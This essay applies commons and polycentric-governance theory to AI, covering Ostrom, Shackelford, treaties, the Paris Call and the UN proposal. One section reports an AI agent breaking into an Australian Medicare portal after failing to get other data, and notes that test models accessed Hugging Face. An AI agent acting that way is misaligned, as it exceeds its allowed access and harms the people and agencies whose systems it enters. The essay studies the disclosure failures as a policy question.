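Ostrom's fishers shared a stock of fish. The 2022 article comes closest to naming an equivalent for AI with Raymond and Kimberly Houser's argument that countries should view AI development as a shared global good. Other scholars have tried to identify the shared resource more specifically.

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Garrido-Merchán divides the resources behind AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Models include their weights, the numbers learned during training. Evaluation includes benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He uses Ostrom's eight principles to classify institutions that manage any of these resources collectively. An analyst would ask, for example, who may use a pool of data, who must contribute to it, and who checks whether members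 follow the rules.

Such institutions already exist. In a data cooperative, members own and manage a pool of data together, somewhat as members own a credit union. The BigScience project trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe pool public computing power for researchers.

Garrido-Merchán argues that a dataset will deteriorate if everyone uses it and nobody helps to maintain it, even though copying doesn't deplete it the way fishing depletes a fishery. Copying takes almost no effort, but people still have to select, document and host the data and defend its license, and their time and equipment are limited. The argument comes from Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, who made it about knowledge in general.

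This is a good argument for treating the upkeep of data as a collective action problem, but it does not show that every layer is a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense. Computing power is limited, but its owner can easily turn users away. It is hard to keep people from using published weights, but one person's use does not leave less for others. Benchmarks may fit best, because a public set of test questions becomes less useful once developers train their models on the answers.

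Garrido-Merchán uses "commons" more broadly. He defines a commons by whether a community makes the decisions together, while depletion affects how hard the arrangement is to sustain. A computing cluster run by its users could therefore be a commons, but a company's similar private cluster would not be. Kouper, Jolley and colleagues (2025) say in *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI* that AI can be a club good, a private good or a public good depending on the context. Shackelford had reached much the same conclusion about the internet.

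The choice of which resource to treat as a commons affects the remedy. Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, focus on the writing and images that AI companies use for training. They fear a tragedy of the commons in which companies keep using this material while its unpaid creators have less reason to produce more. They propose recording ownership with non-fungible tokens (unique digital certificates) and collecting license fees through automated contracts.

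Makridis and Ammons call their approach polycentric, and they want several kinds of organizations to help enforce the rights. But the tokens would create exclusive ownership where there may have been none, so their plan resembles the private property that some of Hardin's followers recommended. They also acknowledge that enforcement is a major gap in how people currently use such tokens.

These proposals all concern the materials people use to build AI. Safety is a different kind of shared good, which economists call a public good. If developers avoid a disaster, everyone benefits, including companies that did nothing to prevent it, and one person's safety does not reduce another's. A company that delays a model for further testing takes the loss itself, while its competitors share the benefit and may overtake it. Shackelford and his co-authors touch on this problem by citing Stephen Cave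 and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of an "AI race" encourages developers to cut corners on ethics and safety.

Ostrom's fishers reduce their own future catch if they take too many fish. An unsafe AI system, however, may mainly harm people who had no part in building it, so an agreement among developers could suit the developers and still leave everyone else at risk. Those people would need a say in the rules, but there are too many of them to meet and set rules together as the members of a fishing cooperative can.

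Sharing resources can also conflict with safety. A community that manages model weights as a commons will usually want many people to use and improve them. But once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back from someone who removes the model's safeguards.

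## Polycentric governance compared with a single treaty or national regulation

The main alternatives to polycentric governance are a single global treaty and separate regulation by each government. Shackelford thinks neither is enough alone. In his 2016 article, he recommends combining both with industry self-regulation, public-private partnerships, and bilateral and regional agreements.

### The case against relying on one treaty or one government

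Shackelford's main objection to a single treaty is that the interests of the major powers rarely align across a whole subject. Building institutions also takes time, money and political capital, so leaders often find it easier to work in small groups. The largest greenhouse gas emitters, for example, have their own forum, so they do not have to wait for every member of the UN climate convention.

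Free riders add to the difficulty, because a government that cannot check whether others are keeping their promises has less reason to keep its own. At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, China and some other countries resisted letting inspectors monitor their compliance. Shackelford found that many agreements on shared resources lack provisions for verification and enforcement.

Shackelford says less about purely national control. He worries that governments seeking more power over the internet are fracturing its governance just as cyberattacks increase. But he wants countries to pass cybercrime laws and set up emergency response teams. He praises the 2014 cybersecurity framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a flexible guide that draws on industry practice.

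The 2015 Paris climate agreement is close to what Shackelford has in mind. Each government sets its own target, and the treaty requires all of them to report publicly on their progress. He calls this a polycentric approach, which makes his position more moderate than it may first appear but also harder to test. If polycentric governance can include treaties, national laws and private standards in any proportion, almost any success will count as evidence for it. A fair test would compare arrangements with and without someone in control of the whole.

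### What 16 agreements can show

International-relations scholars use "regime" to mean a set of rules and roles that governs some activity. Shackelford borrows "regime complex" from a 2009 paper on climate policy by the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor. In a regime complex, several regimes cover the same issue "without clear hierarchy". A regime complex covers only international rules, so it is narrower than polycentric governance, which also includes the rules that cities, companies and engineers make for themselves.

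Shackelford compared 16 international agreements on whaling, Antarctica, the oceans, the atmosphere, outer space and cyberspace. These are seven of them, with his figures:

| Agreement | Members | Months from signing to taking effect | Reservations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 49 | 19 | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | 102 | 8 | Yes |
| Moon Treaty | 15 | 55 | No |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 166 | 143 | No |
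| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 197 | 15 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 192 | 99 | No |
| Budapest Convention (cybercrime) | 41 | 31 | Yes |

Seven of the 16 agreements allow reservations, which let a country join but opt out of particular provisions. Shackelford thought reservations could weaken an agreement, and he took their absence from the main climate treaties as a sign of strength. The Moon Treaty also forbids them, but almost no countries have joined it.

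He also concluded that climate agreements were taking longer to enter into force, giving figures of 15 months for the Montreal Protocol, 21 for the UN climate convention and 99 for the Kyoto Protocol. The Kyoto figure is too high, since governments adopted the protocol in December 1997 and it took effect about 86 months later, in February 2005. Three treaties are also a very small sample for inferring a trend, and the next one, the Paris Agreement, took effect in November 2016, less than 11 months after its adoption.

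When Shackelford was writing, the Budapest Convention of 2001 was the only treaty that dealt specifically with cybercrime, so he could not look for trends in cyberspace treaties. The UN General Assembly adopted a second cybercrime convention in December 2024. This is some evidence against his pessimism about global treaties, although a treaty on crime requires less of the major powers than one that would restrain their own hackers.

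Shackelford's overall verdict was cautious. He thought existing rules were clearly better than none, citing the growth of online commerce and the rarity of cyberterrorism. But cybercrime and spying were costing more than $400 billion a year, and governments appeared to be acquiring more sophisticated cyber weapons. He wrote that these developments cast doubt on Ostrom's view that internet governance had been relatively successful.

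This evidence cannot show that polycentric governance works better than the alternatives. All 16 cases are treaties, so the comparison includes no resource that governments managed through national law alone. Membership and speed measure how willing governments are to join, and they may be willing only because a treaty requires little of them. Shackelford admits that such comparisons can at best reveal correlations. Even if some rules are better than none, a single strong authority might still work better than many weak ones.

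The Montreal Protocol is probably the best evidence for a single treaty. Nearly every country joined, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals collapsed. To discourage free riding, the protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and its fund helped developing countries pay for the transition. But its task was unusually easy, because few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available.

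### Gridlock, inequality and reluctant powers

Shackelford, citing Keohane and Victor, acknowledges that a highly fragmented system can produce gridlock instead of innovation. If two bodies issue conflicting rules and neither outranks the other, the conflict may last indefinitely. In reply, he draws partly on the political scientist Hugh Ward, who argues that countries that belong to several regimes become part of a wider network and build relationships that encourage cooperation. Shackelford hopes these links will lead to common codes of conduct.

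A central body can get stuck as well, especially if it needs every member's consent. When one country blocks a global negotiation, the other governments in a polycentric system can go ahead without that country. This helps if each participant's effort does some good by itself, but much less if the country that refuses is the one causing the problem.

Without a multilateral framework, developing countries may not get the money and technology they need to secure their networks, and small groups of powerful states have little reason to include them. Shackelford refers to what Garrett Hardin called "lifeboat ethics," in which the poor are left behind if there is not room for everyone. He proposes giving the cyber powers greater responsibilities, including helping countries that are at risk of becoming havens for cybercriminals, but does not explain who would make sure they meet these responsibilities.

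Small forums may also fail to attract powerful states. A government that dislikes a proposal can hide behind other objectors in a large meeting but has to refuse openly in a meeting of two or three. Shackelford adds that the leading cyber powers have long avoided negotiating with one another about how to verify an agreement or identify an attacker, because they benefit from their current advantages. He thought progress toward a cybersecurity code of conduct between the United States and China cast doubt on this objection, although he criticized the code's secrecy. In September 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, which shows that rivals can reach a deal in a small forum, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

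Polycentric systems can also deteriorate from within. Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and Kellner found that researchers had paid too little attention to how these systems change over time. They propose tracing a system from its context to its operating arrangements, then to the outcomes, and finally to how those outcomes change the arrangements.

Suppose large banks in a threat-sharing group take more information than they give. Smaller members notice this and report less, so the group becomes less useful. The members with the best security teams then leave to form a private group. The system now protects fewer people, even though nobody has broken a rule.

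In the Ostrom Workshop's video, McGinnis says he wants participants to look after the system themselves, but this is itself a collective action problem. Monitoring and repairing a system takes effort, and each participant would prefer that someone else do it.

### One reckless developer

Climate change suits Ostrom's argument for local action because emissions add up, so a city that emits less helps a little whatever other cities do. Some risks from AI may not add up in this way. If a single developer could cause worldwide harm, for instance by losing control of a powerful system, good rules elsewhere might not prevent it.

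How much they help depends on how the risk is spread among developers. If ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk is about 9.6 percent, and strict rules that made nine of them perfectly safe would cut it to 1 percent. If instead one reckless developer has a 10 percent chance and the other nine have 0.1 percent each, the total is about 10.8 percent, and making the nine careful developers perfectly safe would cut it only to 10 percent. The rules could even increase the risk if they slowed the careful developers down and let the reckless one take the lead.

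In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed centralizing advanced AI development in a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to do it. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though development of narrower AI systems could continue. They did not address whether such a moratorium was politically feasible.

Shackelford's objection to single treaties applies most directly to feasibility. A consortium could stop a reckless developer only if that developer's government joined or if the members could force it to comply. It would also remove the backup that independent authorities can provide when one of them makes a mistake.

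In a 2020 paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp thought a well-designed central regime could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate institutions were organizing themselves or were inadequate.

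A later polycentric proposal does not solve the problem either. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth center of power alongside people, states and companies. They want a federal, polycentric system of checks and balances among the four. But they say their proposals rely on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies, and a reckless developer may be in a country without them.

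A group of countries can sometimes restrain an outsider by controlling something the outsider needs. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so the governments of a few countries can limit who gets them. This gives polycentric governance some way of dealing with a developer that ignores everyone else's rules, but it would do little about one that already had enough chips or was based in a country that supplied them.

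### Who should have known about the Medicare breach?

An incident in Australia is a smaller test, though Shackelford does not discuss it in the works described here. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

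Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

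OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response.

Services Australia needed to know first because it could fix the vulnerability, followed soon afterward by the national cybersecurity authorities, because the agent had tried more than one government site. OpenAI was the obvious source because it held the records of its agent's actions.

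It is less clear what rule required OpenAI to tell anyone. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency said in its own plans that it had no legal power to make third parties share information about breaches affecting the credentials it issues. Those plans concern organizations that hold Medicare numbers, not AI developers, but the gap is similar. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have included this breach. The report would also have gone to California, not Australia.

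Australia had overlapping authorities. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published a notice on July 24 about a different incident, in which OpenAI models being tested accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. So at least one agency was already following this kind of behavior, but the notice about Medicare still went to a public inbox.

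A simple rule could have prevented much of the delay, for example by requiring developers to notify both the owner of the affected system and the national cybersecurity agency within a few days of confirming a breach. Such a rule would address the 29 days between August 12 and OpenAI's email, and a duty to pass reports on could shorten the nine days inside government. The rule would not have helped with the first 54 days, when OpenAI would have needed to monitor its own agents better.

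Australia could adopt this rule alone, and its government is considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. A smaller country might have trouble getting a foreign company to comply, which is a good reason for an international rule. There is a precedent in nuclear safety. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others if a nuclear accident could affect them. A narrow treaty of this kind would fit within Shackelford's approach.

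### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Two initiatives in November 2026 took different approaches to international cooperation on AI. The first was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, which is separate from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. Its text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives one reason for cooperation that Shackelford would recognize, namely that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

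The signers promise to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to maintain ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

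The Dutch list of signers has nine countries, including France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Canada's list, which was open to additions, had six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power.

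The Medicare breach suggests that CeSIA has a point. OpenAI signed, and the promise about internal use covers the kind of model that broke into the portal. But on incident reporting, the signers only recognize the value of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline for notifying an affected country. Australia is on neither list, so it may not benefit from whatever the signers set up.

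The second initiative is more ambitious. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Participants proposed shared regional pools of computing power for countries that lack it. This addressed the complaint that small clubs leave poorer countries behind, although the summit had no power to make anyone pay.

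The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to verify risks. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he says earned public trust because society held their makers accountable.

One of Guterres's examples was aviation, which has common international standards, but national authorities certify aircraft and investigate most accidents. He was not proposing a single world regulator. A UN framework like aviation's would add shared minimum standards to a polycentric system. It would centralize control only if one body could decide who may train or release an AI model.

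The two initiatives differ mainly in whom they include and how much they demand. The Paris Call could start quickly because it included only those willing to sign and asked fairly little of them. Guterres wants every government to take part and also wants independent oversight, so he needs the consent of countries that did not join the Paris Call. President Trump favors a third approach. In September he had technology executives sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

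Shackelford's theory suggests that the Paris group will produce results sooner than the UN talks. The theory would gain support if the signers published comparable test results and began warning affected countries promptly while the UN talks stalled. It would lose support if the signers did neither, or if governments agreed on a framework with real oversight before Guterres's deadline of November 2027.
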